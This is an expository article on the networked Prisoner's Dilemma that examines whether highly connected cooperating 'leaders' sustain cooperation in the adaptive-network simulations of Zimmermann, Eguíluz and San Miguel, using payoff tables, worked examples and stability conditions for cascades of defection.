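# Do well-connected cooperators sustain cooperation on networks? Leaders in the networked Prisoner's Dilemma

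## The Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, and the claim about leaders

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker soon added the story about two prisoners. Economists, biologists and sociologists have since used it to study how cooperation can last among individuals who gain by withholding it.

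In the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent plays only with the agents it is linked to. Defection takes over a population whose members meet at random, but it need not take over a network. In a group of simulations published between 2000 and 2005, agents could also replace some of their partners, and most of the population usually ended up cooperating. A few cooperators with very many links appeared to sustain this cooperation, and the researchers called them leaders. It is not clear that the leaders had this effect, because agents may gain links by cooperating.

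### The game

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs are possible: T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his computer tournaments of the repeated game. The entries below are the payoffs to the player who picks the row.

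| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who wants the higher payoff therefore defects whatever the other does, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Some definitions add the condition R ≥ (T + S)/2, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Axelrod and two earlier authors. It ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The condition holds here because R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

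One common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The payoffs are then R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0, as *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) sets out, and the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c describes the whole game. Many simulations instead fix R = 1 and P = S = 0 and vary only T, usually between 1 and 2. This is strictly a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player facing a defector gets 0 whether they cooperate or defect.

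Now suppose that a fraction f of a large population cooperates and that partners meet at random. A cooperator earns Rf + S(1 − f) on average and a defector earns Tf + P(1 − f), which is more at every value of f. If strategies that earn more than the population average spread and the others shrink, the fraction of cooperators changes at the rate

df/dt = f(1 − f)[(R − T)f + (S − P)(1 − f)],

which is the form that Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues (2005) give in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*. Both terms in the square brackets are negative, so f falls to zero from any starting point below 1. With the payoffs in the table and half the population cooperating, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. A population made up entirely of cooperators would stay as it is, but one defector is enough to start the slide.

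### Playing with neighbours

A network consists of nodes, which here are agents, and links between pairs of them. Linked agents are neighbours. In most of the models, each agent has a single strategy, which is either to cooperate with all its neighbours or to defect against all of them. It then adds up what it earned over all its links (its accumulated payoff) and may copy the strategy of a neighbour that earned more. In the simplest version of this copying rule, imitate-the-best, an agent adopts the strategy of whichever agent earned the most among itself and its neighbours.

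These agents do not remember past encounters or think ahead, so they cannot rely on reciprocity, the usual explanation of cooperation between two players who meet repeatedly. Lasting cooperation must instead come from the pattern of links and from agents copying one another.

Because payoffs are added up across links, a cooperator with many links can earn more than a defector with few. Suppose a cooperator has ten links, nine to other cooperators and one to a defector. With the payoffs in the table, it earns 27. If the defector has four links, all to cooperators, it earns 20, even though it took 5 from its game with this cooperator, who got nothing. Under imitate-the-best, the defector will then switch to cooperation unless another of its neighbours earns more than 27 by defecting. Having many links helps defectors too, since a defector with ten cooperating neighbours earns 50.

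Cooperation can survive even where every agent has the same number of links. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this in 1992 with agents on a square lattice, a grid in which each agent plays with those around it. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each agent has four neighbours, shows why. A straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 3R + S, or 9. The cooperator just behind it earns 12. A defector at the border has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting neighbours, and earns T + 3P, or 8. The border cooperator copies the higher-earning cooperator behind it, so it keeps cooperating. The border defector's highest-earning neighbour is the cooperator across the border, so it switches to cooperation. The cluster of cooperators grows as long as 3R +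 S exceeds T + 3P.

Nowak and May mostly used eight neighbours, sometimes with an extra game against oneself, and set R = 1 and P = S = 0. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), work through the border payoffs for the version without the extra game. A border cooperator earns 5, the cooperators behind it earn 8, and a border defector earns 3T. Cooperators therefore advance along a straight front when T is below 5/3, the front stands still when T is between 5/3 and 8/3, and defectors advance when T is above 8/3. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, the two strategies keep invading each other, and their proportions settle at values that hardly depend on the starting mix. When T is only slightly above 1, a lone defector among cooperators earns more than any agent near it, so all its neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then reduce one another's payoffs, and the eight converts go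 back to cooperating. Isolated cooperators do much worse than cooperators in compact blocks.

The result assumes that all agents revise their strategies at the same moment and never make a mistake, which keeps the fronts straight. When agents revise one at a time and noise occasionally leads them to copy a poorer neighbour, the fronts become ragged, which favours defectors. Szabó and Fáth report that on a lattice where each agent has four neighbours, with a moderate amount of this noise, cooperators die out once T passes about 1.07.

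### Position in a network

Agents on a lattice are all equally well connected, except at the edges. Social networks are more uneven, and researchers describe an agent's place in them with several measures of centrality. The simplest is degree, the number of links an agent has. A hub is an agent whose degree is far above the average, whatever strategy it plays. Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents. An agent can have very low degree but high betweenness. For example, if an agent has just two links, one into each of two otherwise separate groups, every path from one group to the other runs through it.

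Degree affects the game more directly than betweenness because it determines how many payoffs an agent collects and how many others could copy it. Betweenness matters for whether a strategy can spread from one part of the network to another. A finding about one measure may not hold for the other.

It also matters whether the links can change. On a fixed network they can't, so each agent's degree is set before play begins. On an adaptive network, links change with the results of the game, for instance when a dissatisfied agent drops a partner and looks for another. The rewiring rate, p, is the probability per time step that an agent entitled to replace a link does so. The network is fixed when p = 0. At p = 1, links change as quickly as strategies do, so an agent's degree depends partly on how it has played.

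### The claim and its three parts

The simulations with leaders used adaptive networks. A leader is a cooperator that earns more than any of its neighbours and that some of them copy; the term does not imply ambition or authority. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2001), in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, concluded that the cooperative final state depended on a small number of extremely well-connected cooperators and could not be understood by looking at the average agent. Eguíluz and colleagues later wrote, in a fuller account, that leaders "play an essential role in sustaining a highly cooperative stable regime".

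Three separate propositions are folded into this:

1. Central agents cooperate more than other agents do.
2. The cooperation of central agents causes others to cooperate.
3. Both of these remain true when the rules of the model change.

Comparing the degrees of cooperators and defectors once the simulation has settled is enough to test the proposition about who cooperates, but it cannot establish that central cooperators cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population, studied by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. They can change only whom they choose to play with, and they more often choose partners who have given them high payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperators and defectors alike end up choosing only cooperators, so cooperators take part in far more games. A map of these interactions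 would show cooperators at the centre and defectors at the margin. But the strategies are fixed, so no agent's cooperation has made another agent cooperate.

In the model with leaders, both processes happen together. Defectors search at random for new partners. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how a defector that links to a leader richer than itself copies the leader and becomes a cooperator, giving the leader one more link. The newcomer cooperates because of the leader, and the leader is better connected because it was already a rich cooperator when the newcomer arrived. The link looks the same in the finished network whichever process produced it.

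The problem is at least as serious among people. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) starts from the observation that people who can choose their partners drop ties to defectors, and predicts that people with more concern for others will attract and keep more cooperative partners. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) draws the general distinction between influence, where neighbours become alike by affecting each other, and selection, where people who are already alike become neighbours.

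Fixing the network removes selection, since nobody can gain a link by cooperating, but it does not show who influenced whom. A cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators may have converted its neighbors or been converted by them.

Better evidence comes from forcing a hub to switch strategy while leaving everything else unchanged, then comparing the result with the same switch forced on an ordinary agent. The direction of the switch also matters. If defection spreads from a hub that was forced to defect, this shows that a defecting hub does damage, but not that the hub's earlier cooperation had persuaded anyone to cooperate. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) measured the spread of cooperative and selfish behaviour separately because one might be more contagious than the other.

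### Where the models differ

The claim holds under some changes to the model's rules but not under others. Eguíluz and colleagues listed several of their modelling choices as worth varying, and later researchers have varied most of them.

Models differ in the network they start from. It may be a lattice, a random network in which most degrees lie near the average, or a small world, in which tight local groups are only a few steps apart. In these networks, any large hubs have to form during the game. The starting network may also be scale-free, with degrees that follow a power law, so that a few agents have very many links from the outset. The open question is then which strategy these hubs will play.

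If links can change, the model needs a rule for who can change them. Some rules let only defectors drop partners, and others let cooperators leave defectors too. The new partner may be a random agent, a neighbour's neighbour or someone with a good record, and may or may not be able to refuse. If cooperators can leave defectors, they have a defence that doesn't depend on leaders.

The earlier comparison depends on how payoffs are counted. The cooperator with ten links beat the defector with four by 27 to 20 in accumulated payoff. Dividing by the number of links gives the cooperator an average of 2.7 and the defector 5, so the defector then has no reason to copy the cooperator. Neither method is obviously correct. Eguíluz and colleagues point out that comparing averages requires each agent to know how many neighbours its neighbours have. A model could also deduct a charge for each link, which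 would fall most heavily on hubs.

Copying rules range from imitate-the-best to much looser ones. A common alternative picks two neighbours at random, x and y, and lets x adopt y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(Uₓ − Uᵧ)/K]),

where Uₓ and Uᵧ are their payoffs and K sets the amount of noise. If y earns one unit more than x, then x copies it with probability 0.73 when K = 1 and almost certainly when K = 0.1. If y earns one unit less, x still copies it about a quarter of the time at K = 1. Other models have agents copy the majority of their neighbours, or learn from their own past payoffs and copy no one, and in those a leader's wealth may count for nothing.

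Noise can also enter when agents switch strategy spontaneously or misjudge what a neighbour earned. Agents may revise their strategies all together or one at a time. Errors follow the same rules whether an agent has three neighbours or seventy, but an error by the agent with seventy can directly affect many more agents.

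## Simulation evidence: the model in which cooperative leaders appeared

The physicists Martín Zimmermann, Víctor Eguíluz and Maxi San Miguel built the model in which leaders appeared and revised it over several papers. *Cooperation in an Adaptive Network* (Zimmermann, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2000) presented the first version, and the longest account was published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2005.

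The agents start with random links and random strategies, and 60% of them initially cooperate. Each time step has three stages, and all agents go through each stage together.

1. Play: each agent plays once with every neighbour and adds up its payoffs.
2. Copy: each agent revises its strategy by imitate-the-best.
3. Rewire: some defectors replace a link to another defector, with probability p.

An agent is "satisfied" if none of its neighbours is richer than it is, and "unsatisfied" otherwise. An unsatisfied cooperator whose richest neighbour also cooperates copies that neighbour and so keeps cooperating.

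Only links between two defectors can be replaced. *Spatial Prisoner´s Dilemma in an Adaptive Network*, a set of slides by Eguiluz, Zimmermann and San Miguel, explains this rule by comparing what each kind of pair earns jointly. Two cooperators earn 2R, a cooperator and a defector earn T + S, and two defectors earn 2P. With R = 1 and P = S = 0, the sums are 2, T and 0, so two defectors have the least reason to stay together. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would like to leave and the defector would like to stay. The modellers treat these wishes as cancelling out, so a cooperator can never drop a defector.

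The defector draws its new partner at random from the whole network, and the partner always accepts. Keeping a link doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and a cooperator gets S = 0 from a defector, so accepting can't lower the cooperator's payoff, though it could if S were negative. Every dropped link is replaced, so the total stays at 40,000 links for 10,000 agents, with a mean degree of 8. The searching defector's degree stays the same, the defector it dropped loses a link, and the new partner gains one.

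A rich, well-connected cooperator is no more likely to be drawn than any other agent, but it keeps more of its links. Agents never drop a link between two cooperators, so that link lasts as long as both keep cooperating. A defector can lose its links to other defectors at any step.

### Which links the defectors replace

The rewiring rule differs between papers. In 2001 Zimmermann and colleagues let an unsatisfied defector replace any of its links to other defectors, each with probability p. In the 2004 physics article by Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, the agent can replace only its link to the defector it has just copied. Eguíluz and colleagues used essentially this narrower rule in the sociology paper.

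The difference matters when comparing results at the same p. Suppose an unsatisfied defector has five defecting neighbours and copies the richest. At p = 1, it replaces all five links in one step under the 2001 rule, but only one under the later rule. At p = 0.1, it replaces an average of 0.5 and 0.1 links respectively. The choice of rule seems to affect the speed of rewiring more than the outcome. In 2001 Zimmermann and colleagues also tried replacing only the link to the richest defecting neighbour, and found qualitatively similar results.

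Readers could also be confused about who may rewire. Szabó and Fáth restrict rewiring to unsatisfied players "who have become defectors", which could be read as excluding those who were already defecting. The sociology paper states explicitly that an agent need not have changed strategy to drop a link. Under its rule, an exploited cooperator can leave its exploiter, but only after copying the exploiter and becoming a defector.

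### An example with six agents

Eguíluz and colleagues illustrate the rules with six agents, five cooperators (a to e) and one defector (f), with R = 1, T = 1.3 and P = S = 0. The links in the table below are the only ones that fit the payoffs and copying they describe.

| Agent | Plays | Neighbours | Payoff | Copies | Plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate | c, f | 1 | c | Cooperate |
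| b | Cooperate | d, e, f | 2 | f | Defect |
| c | Cooperate | a, d, e | 3 | nobody | Cooperate |
| d | Cooperate | b, c | 2 | c | Cooperate |
| e | Cooperate | b, c | 2 | c | Cooperate |
| f | Defect | a, b | 2.6 | nobody | Defect |

The defector f exploits agents a and b and is richer than both. Agent a keeps cooperating because it is also linked to c, which is richer than f. Agent b has no neighbour richer than f, so it copies f and becomes a defector. With probability p, it then drops f and draws a new partner, which in the published illustration is agent a.

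The illustration ends there. Under the model's rules, agent b now defects against three cooperators, a, d and e, and earns 3.9. That is more than c's 3, so all three copy b. Agent c then has no cooperating neighbours, earns nothing and defects one step later, leaving no cooperators. The result is the same if b draws c instead of a.

Suppose instead that b keeps its link to f, which happens with probability 1 − p. It then earns 2.6 from d and e, and nothing from f. Agent c still earns 3, so a, d and e go on cooperating. Now f is the poorer defector, with a payoff of 1.3, and it copies b and may in turn drop its link to b. If f draws c as its new partner, it earns 2.6, less than c's 3, so it copies c and becomes a cooperator. The network settles with five cooperators, c has four links instead of three, and b remains the only defector, exploiting d and e. If f draws d or e, the network settles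 with two defectors.

A single random draw determines whether nearly all of these six agents cooperate or all of them defect. A defector that finds one more cooperator to exploit easily overtakes a cooperator with three links.

### How much cooperation the model produced

Most of the simulations had 10,000 agents and a mean degree of 8, with R = 1, S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. P was 0.1 in the 2001 paper and 0 in the later ones, and Eguíluz and colleagues report that varying P within this range makes no significant difference. The table gives the share of agents cooperating after 300 time steps in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2001 simulations, averaged over ten starting conditions. The network was either fixed (p = 0) or fully adaptive (p = 1).

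| T | Mean degree 4, fixed | Mean degree 4, adaptive | Mean degree 8, fixed | Mean degree 8, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 89% | 94.2% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 1.15 | 87% | 94.7% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1.35 | 59% | 92.0% | 58% | 98.8% |
| 1.55 | 31% | 90.0% | 38% | 98.8% |
| 1.75 | 9% | 88.5% | 3% | 98.3% |
| 1.95 | 4% | 88.9% | 1% | 96.2% |

At T = 1.75 and a mean degree of 8, cooperation was 3% on the fixed network and 98.3% on the adaptive one. As T rose, cooperation fell steeply on fixed networks but hardly changed on adaptive ones.

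In another run, the network stayed fixed for 150 steps and then became adaptive. Cooperation rose once the links could change, and the network settled into a steady state in which neither strategies nor links changed. Together with the table, this run is good evidence that rewiring raises cooperation in the model. It does not isolate the effect of the leaders, because rewiring also changes the links of ordinary agents.

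This effect is surprising because the rule lets defectors find new victims and gives cooperators no way to escape. According to Eguíluz and colleagues, successful defectors destroy the source of their own payoffs. Their victims copy them, become defectors who no longer provide them with a payoff, and move their links elsewhere. Some of these new defectors link to a cooperator that has many cooperating partners and a higher payoff than theirs, so they copy it and cooperate again. This requires cooperators with enough cooperating partners to get higher payoffs than the defectors that link to them.

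The model reached its steady state in about 10 steps at p = 1 and about 1,000 at p = 0.01. The main results also held when agents updated one at a time and when all agents began with the same number of links. The second check helps show where leaders come from, because no agent started with more links than the others. Even in the ordinary random networks, an agent's initial degree did not determine its final role.

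However, a large enough share of the agents has to cooperate at the start. With fewer initial cooperators, more runs end in total defection. The network can't recover from that state because, although the defectors keep switching partners, no cooperators are left for them to copy.

At T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, Eguíluz and colleagues found that 80% of runs with 1,000 agents ended in total defection, compared with 6% of runs with 10,000 agents. They describe this trap as a finite-size effect, meaning that it becomes rarer as the population grows. These later results qualify the 2000 paper, which reported that the model always reached a steady state with enhanced cooperation in the range of settings considered.

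These failures are easy to miss in the headline figures. In the 2004 article, Zimmermann and colleagues report cooperation above 80% on adaptive networks, but they note that this average leaves out the runs that ended in total defection. In the sociology paper, cooperation is above 90% for every positive p, but the analysis likewise concentrates on steady states in which cooperators survive. If any run behind the table's 98.3% ended in total defection, it must also have been left out, because one such run in ten would have lowered the average to 90% or less.

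The omission changes the conclusion for small populations. If 80% of runs with 1,000 agents have no cooperation, average cooperation over all runs is at most 20%. Cooperation was 38% in the fixed network of 10,000 agents, at the slightly lower T of 1.55. Nobody reports the matching figure for a fixed network of 1,000 agents, but slow rewiring probably lowers average cooperation in a population of that size. The expected benefit of an adaptive network therefore depends on having many agents or, probably, fast rewiring.

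### Leaders, conformists and exploiters

In a steady state no two defectors are linked, barring exact ties in payoff, because the one with the lower payoff would still be looking for a new partner. Every defector therefore earns its entire payoff from cooperators. It must earn more than each of these neighbours, or it would copy one of them. It must also earn less than the cooperator that each neighbour copies, or that neighbour would turn to defection. If T = 1.75, for example, a defector with eight cooperating neighbours earns 14. Each of the eight must earn less than 14 and have another neighbour, a cooperator, that earns more than 14.

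Eguíluz and colleagues divide the agents in such a state into leaders, conformists and exploiters. The richest cooperator is the absolute leader. Conformists, who make up most of the population, are cooperators that copy a richer cooperating neighbour. Exploiters are the remaining defectors. Agents in all three roles follow the same rules, and an agent can pass through several roles before the network settles.

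The rules guarantee that every steady state with cooperators has an absolute leader who is also the richest agent in the network. If the richest agent were a defector, the cooperators beside it would copy it, so the state would not be steady. Finding a rich cooperator at the top of each settled network is therefore not in itself evidence that leaders produce cooperation. The rules do not determine how large the leaders become.

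The researchers drew an arrow from each conformist to the neighbour it copies. The arrows form trees, each with a leader at the top. In one run with 10,000 agents, T = 1.75 and p = 0.1, the absolute leader's tree contained about half the population. Leaders in this model have only tens of links, so nearly all of these followers copied the leader indirectly, through a chain of other agents.

The size of such a following does not show how many agents the leader keeps from defecting. In the 2001 figures, about 170 of the 10,000 agents defected at T = 1.75. If each defector had around eight links, about 1,400 links joined defectors to cooperators. By this rough estimate, at least 85% of the cooperators had no defecting neighbour and would have cooperated at the next step whichever neighbour they copied. For the cooperators beside a defector, having a richer cooperator to copy did prevent defection.

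The trees show how defection could spread. If a leader starts to defect and is still the richest agent its neighbours can see, they copy the defection, and the agents below them in the tree may follow. In one run, Eguíluz and colleagues forced the absolute leader to defect, which set off a cascade in which defection spread from neighbour to neighbour through much of the network.

### Wealth and links

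Defectors became rarer on adaptive networks, but their average payoff was higher than that of cooperators, while on fixed networks it was lower. Their payoff is higher on an adaptive network because all of a defector's remaining links go to cooperators, and the defector receives T from each one. With the same 2001 figures and eight links per defector, defectors would average 14 and cooperators a little under 8.

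According to the equation for a population whose members meet at random, a strategy with such an advantage should spread. It does not spread here because agents copy their richest neighbour, regardless of what each strategy earns on average, and a few cooperators earn more than any defector in the network. The table shows how unusual these cooperators are by comparing the leader, which Zimmermann and colleagues defined in 2001 as the cooperator with the most links, with the best-connected defector. The figures are averages over 30 starting conditions with a mean degree of 8 and p = 1.

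| T | Leader's links | Leader's payoff | Best-connected defector's links | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 1.35 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 11.7 | 15.8 |
| 1.55 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 11.8 | 18.3 |
| 1.75 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 13.0 | 22.8 |
| 1.95 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 14.0 | 27.4 |

In a random network of this size, the best-connected agent starts with about 20 links. At T = 1.15 the leader finishes with only a few more than that, but at T = 1.95 it has more than three times as many. The best-connected defector's number of links barely changes. Leaders also earn much more than a steady state requires. At T = 1.75, a payoff just above 22.8 would be enough to outdo the best-connected defector, and the leader earns 56.9.

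If centrality means degree, central agents do cooperate more, but only at the very top. That the best-connected agents are mostly cooperators is weak evidence by itself, because 98% of the population cooperates and nearly any group would be mostly cooperators. But no defector is very highly connected. If the 170 defectors had the same spread of degrees as the cooperators, the best-connected defector would be expected to have at least 30 links, but it has only 13. Away from the top, the pattern disappears. The defectors' degrees cluster around 8, the average for the whole network, so the typical cooperator is no better connected than the typical defector.

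As T and p rise, the degree distribution changes from the narrow one of a random network towards an exponential one, and the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean rises from 0.35 towards 1. Zimmermann and colleagues state in the 2004 article that they found no power law, so the model's networks are not scale-free. An exponential distribution falls off much faster than a power law, so the hubs have fewer links than those of scale-free networks of the same size. Payoffs also become more unequal. Their Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, reached up to twice its value in a random network.

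Unlike cooperators on a lattice, those in this model do not need to form compact blocks. Two neighbours of the same agent are hardly more likely to be linked than in a random network, because rewiring raised this clustering by at most 6%. Eguíluz and colleagues contrast their result with earlier simulations of partner choice, in which cooperation survived through close-knit, egalitarian groups that excluded defectors.

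In another version of the model, a searching defector sometimes drew its new partner from its neighbours' neighbours. Choosing only 1% of new links this way raised clustering about a hundredfold and gave the network a small-world structure. Most of the other results hardly changed, so cooperation in this model can exist with tight local groups but does not depend on them.

### Three definitions of a leader

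The papers define a leader in different ways. In the 2001 paper, the leader is the cooperator with the most links, so each network has one. In the sociology paper, a leader is any cooperator with a higher payoff than any of its neighbours, so a network can have many. That paper also defines a single absolute leader, chosen by payoff. The text of the 2004 article describes the agent that the researchers forced to defect as the most connected one, but a caption describes it as the one with the largest payoff.

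In a steady state the choice makes little difference, because all of a leader's neighbours cooperate. A defecting neighbour with a lower payoff would copy the leader and start to cooperate, and the leader would copy one with a higher payoff. Each link adds R = 1 to the leader's payoff, which therefore equals its number of links, as the two leader columns in the table show.

The absolute leader, the richest cooperator, is almost certainly also the best-connected one. Another cooperator could have more links and a lower payoff only if enough of its neighbours defected, and a defector can exploit only cooperators that earn less than it does. At T = 1.75 the best-connected defector earned 22.8, so an exploited cooperator could have had at most about 22 cooperating neighbours. To match the leader's 57 links, it would also have needed about 35 defecting neighbours, out of about 170 defectors in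 the entire network.

Leaders in the broader sense, those with the highest payoff in their own neighbourhood, are a more varied group. Most have many links and above-average payoffs, but the definition requires neither. All neighbours of the absolute leader copy it, since none of them can have a neighbour with a higher payoff, but the neighbours of a lesser leader may copy someone else.

Before the network settles, the definitions can give different leaders. In the six-agent example, b and c both have three links, so they tie for leader under the 2001 definition. But one of b's links goes to a defector, so b earns 2 while c earns 3, and b defects at the next step.

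## Mathematical analysis: when a leader grows, survives or falls

Under imitate-the-best, an agent's next strategy depends only on which agent in its neighbourhood has the highest payoff. We can therefore compare a few payoffs to determine when a well-connected cooperator gains links, keeps cooperating or starts to defect. With R = 1 and S = 0, as in most of the simulations, a cooperator's payoff is the number of its cooperating neighbours. U(x) denotes the payoff of agent x.

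### What a steady state requires

Take a defector d, a cooperator v that it exploits, and the cooperator m that v copies. In their 2004 article, Zimmermann and colleagues give two conditions for a steady state in which some agents cooperate. No two defectors share a link, and for every exploited cooperator

U(v) < U(d) < U(m).

Both conditions follow from the copying and rewiring rules. Together they are also sufficient, because when they hold, every defector is satisfied and no cooperator copies a defector, so nothing changes.

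Part of the finding about leaders is a stability condition, because every exploiter has a richer cooperator two links away. This condition determines which networks can stop changing, but not how much cooperation they contain.

A network can meet a similar condition even when hardly any of its agents cooperate. In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) ran imitate-the-best on a fixed random network of 10,000 agents with exactly eight links each. Half the agents cooperated at the start, and each value of T was run 1,000 times. For T between 1.55 and 1.95, only about one agent in a thousand still cooperated after 100 steps. The stable groups that remained were almost all stars. The simplest was a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperated but had no other cooperating neighbours.

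The centre of such a star earns 8 and each of its neighbours earns 1. A defector next to one of these neighbours usually earns T, which is more than 1 but less than 8, so the neighbour copies the centre and keeps cooperating. The centre meets the definition of a leader, although it has no more links than anyone else and only eight followers.

The star can't grow on a fixed network because the defectors around it are linked only to its outer members, which have lower payoffs than the defectors. On an adaptive network, a searching defector can link directly to the centre.

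### How a leader gains links

A searching defector d gives up a link to another defector, which was worth P, and draws a new partner at random. If the partner is a cooperator c, the new link is worth T, so d's payoff rises by T − P. The payoff of c stays the same because S = 0. If no other defector nearby is richer than these two, one of three things happens next:

- **Conversion.** If c is richer than d, then d copies c and becomes a cooperator. This adds 1 to c's payoff in the next round.
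- **Exploitation.** If d is richer than c, but c has a cooperating neighbour richer than d, then c keeps cooperating and d settles beside it as an exploiter.
- **Spread of defection.** If d is richer than c and all of c's cooperating neighbours, then c copies d and defects.

Suppose T = 1.75, P = 0 and d has four cooperating neighbours before its search. It earns 7, then 8.75 once it finds a fifth. If the fifth earns 12, d converts. If the fifth earns 6 but has a cooperating neighbour that earns 12, d exploits it. If the fifth earns 6 and its richest cooperating neighbour earns 8, the fifth defects. When d has a defecting neighbour richer than c, d can instead copy that neighbour and may then go on searching.

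Now let L be the absolute leader and D the richest defector in the network. L gains from every searching defector that links to it if

U(L) > U(D) + T.

No searching defector earns more than D, and replacing one link adds at most T to its payoff. If nothing else changes in that step, a searching defector that links to L still earns less than L, as do all the defectors it can see. It therefore becomes a cooperator, which gives L one more cooperating neighbour.

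Agents don't seek out the leader, and any one search has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The leader grows because agents make many searches and because it converts the defectors that find it, while poorer cooperators may be exploited or become defectors. It grows fastest when cooperation is rare, because most agents are searching then.

In one run in the 2001 paper by Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, with T = 1.75 and p = 0.05, nearly everyone was defecting at about step 150, but a very rich leader remained. Under the 2001 rule, a defector with eight defecting neighbours replaces an average of 0.4 links per step. If almost all agents replace links at this rate, each agent receives about 0.4 new links per step, or 20 in 50 steps. Cooperation was rising again by about step 200.

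In settled networks the leader's margin is far larger than T. At T = 1.75 and p = 1, the average leader earned 34 more than the best-connected defector. Before the network settles, the margin can be smaller, which makes the inequality a less reliable guide. The 2001 rule lets a defector replace several links at once, so five successful draws would add 5 × (1.75 − 0.1) = 8.25 to its payoff. A cooperator that has just begun to defect can gain even more.

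### The payoff gap that stops defection from climbing

A cooperator i with n defecting neighbours earns U(i), which equals the number of its cooperating neighbours. If it switches to defection, it earns T from each cooperating neighbour and P from each defecting one, for a total of T·U(i) + nP. With 20 cooperating neighbours, T = 1.75 and P = 0, switching raises its payoff from 20 to 35.

Let j be the richer cooperator that i had been copying. When i defects, j loses the payoff of 1 that it had been getting from i. It remains richer than i if

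U(j) − 1 > T·U(i) + nP.

Subtracting U(i) from both sides gives the gap that must separate the two payoffs beforehand:

U(j) − U(i) > (T − 1)·U(i) + nP + 1.

If the gap is this wide, j does not copy i. One step later, i copies j and goes back to cooperating, unless i has a defecting neighbour with a higher payoff than j's.

The same condition applies between j and the cooperator that j copies, and so on up to the leader. A chain is protected if the condition holds at every step. The table below gives the smallest number of cooperating neighbours that each member of a protected chain can have if P = 0.1 and each cooperator below the top has three exploiters. The lowest member has five cooperating neighbours and three exploiters, so it has eight links, the average. At T = 1.55, the cooperator it copies must earn more than 1.55 × 5 + 0.3 + 1 = 9.05, so it needs at least ten cooperating neighbours.

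| Place in the chain | T = 1.55 | T = 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cooperator | 5 | 5 |
| One step up | 10 | 12 |
| Two steps up | 17 | 25 |
| Three steps up | 28 | 51 |
| Four steps up | 45 | 101 |

In the 2001 simulations, leaders averaged 54 links at T = 1.55 and 72 at T = 1.95. A leader of average size could therefore head a protected chain of five cooperators at the lower temptation but only four at the higher one. The chain's length is limited mainly because each payoff must be more than T times the one below it, so the required payoffs grow roughly geometrically. The three exploiters together add only 0.3 to the requirement.

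A steady state does not need gaps this wide, so a network can be perfectly still and yet fragile.

If the gap between i and j is too small, j may keep cooperating. It does so if the cooperator it copies is richer than i has become. Defection passes through j only if i is richer than both j and that cooperator.

These conditions protect only the agents above i. Because i now earns even more, the agents that had been copying it also copy its defection, unless they have a cooperating neighbour that earns more than i. A wide gap can therefore save the leader while a branch of the tree below it defects.

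### How a cascade reaches the leader

Suppose T = 1.75 and P = 0. The leader L has 20 cooperating neighbours, including A, which has 14. A is linked to B, which has 12. B copies A, and A copies L. A defector with eight victims now replaces a link to another defector with a link to B. Assume that L, A and B have no other neighbours in common, that nobody is richer than L, and that no further links change.

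1. The defector earns 9 × 1.75 = 15.75, while A earns 14. B copies the defector.
2. B defects against its 12 cooperating neighbours and earns 21. A has lost B's cooperation and earns 13, and L earns 20. A copies B, as do B's other 11 neighbours.
3. A defects against its 13 remaining cooperating neighbours and earns 22.75. L now earns 19 and copies A.
4. L defects against its 19 remaining cooperating neighbours and earns 33.25. All of them copy it.
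5. L has no cooperating neighbours left and earns nothing.

The outcome depends on small differences. If L had started with 22 cooperating neighbours, its payoff would have been higher than B's at the second step, and A would have kept cooperating. B's other neighbours would still have defected, so B could have exploited only A, for a payoff of 1.75.

In the simulations, such cascades often broke out before the network had settled. Eguíluz and colleagues describe one run in which cooperation rose and collapsed several times. A few steps before each peak, a cooperator received a link from a richer defector and copied that defector. When the cascade began, some defector was richer than the absolute leader. Links between defectors then multiplied, and the degree distribution lost its long tail, again resembling that of a random network.

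In the 2001 runs, cooperation reached its lowest point at about the time a surviving cooperator again became the richest agent in the network. Searching defectors then found and copied this cooperator, which started the next rise in cooperation.

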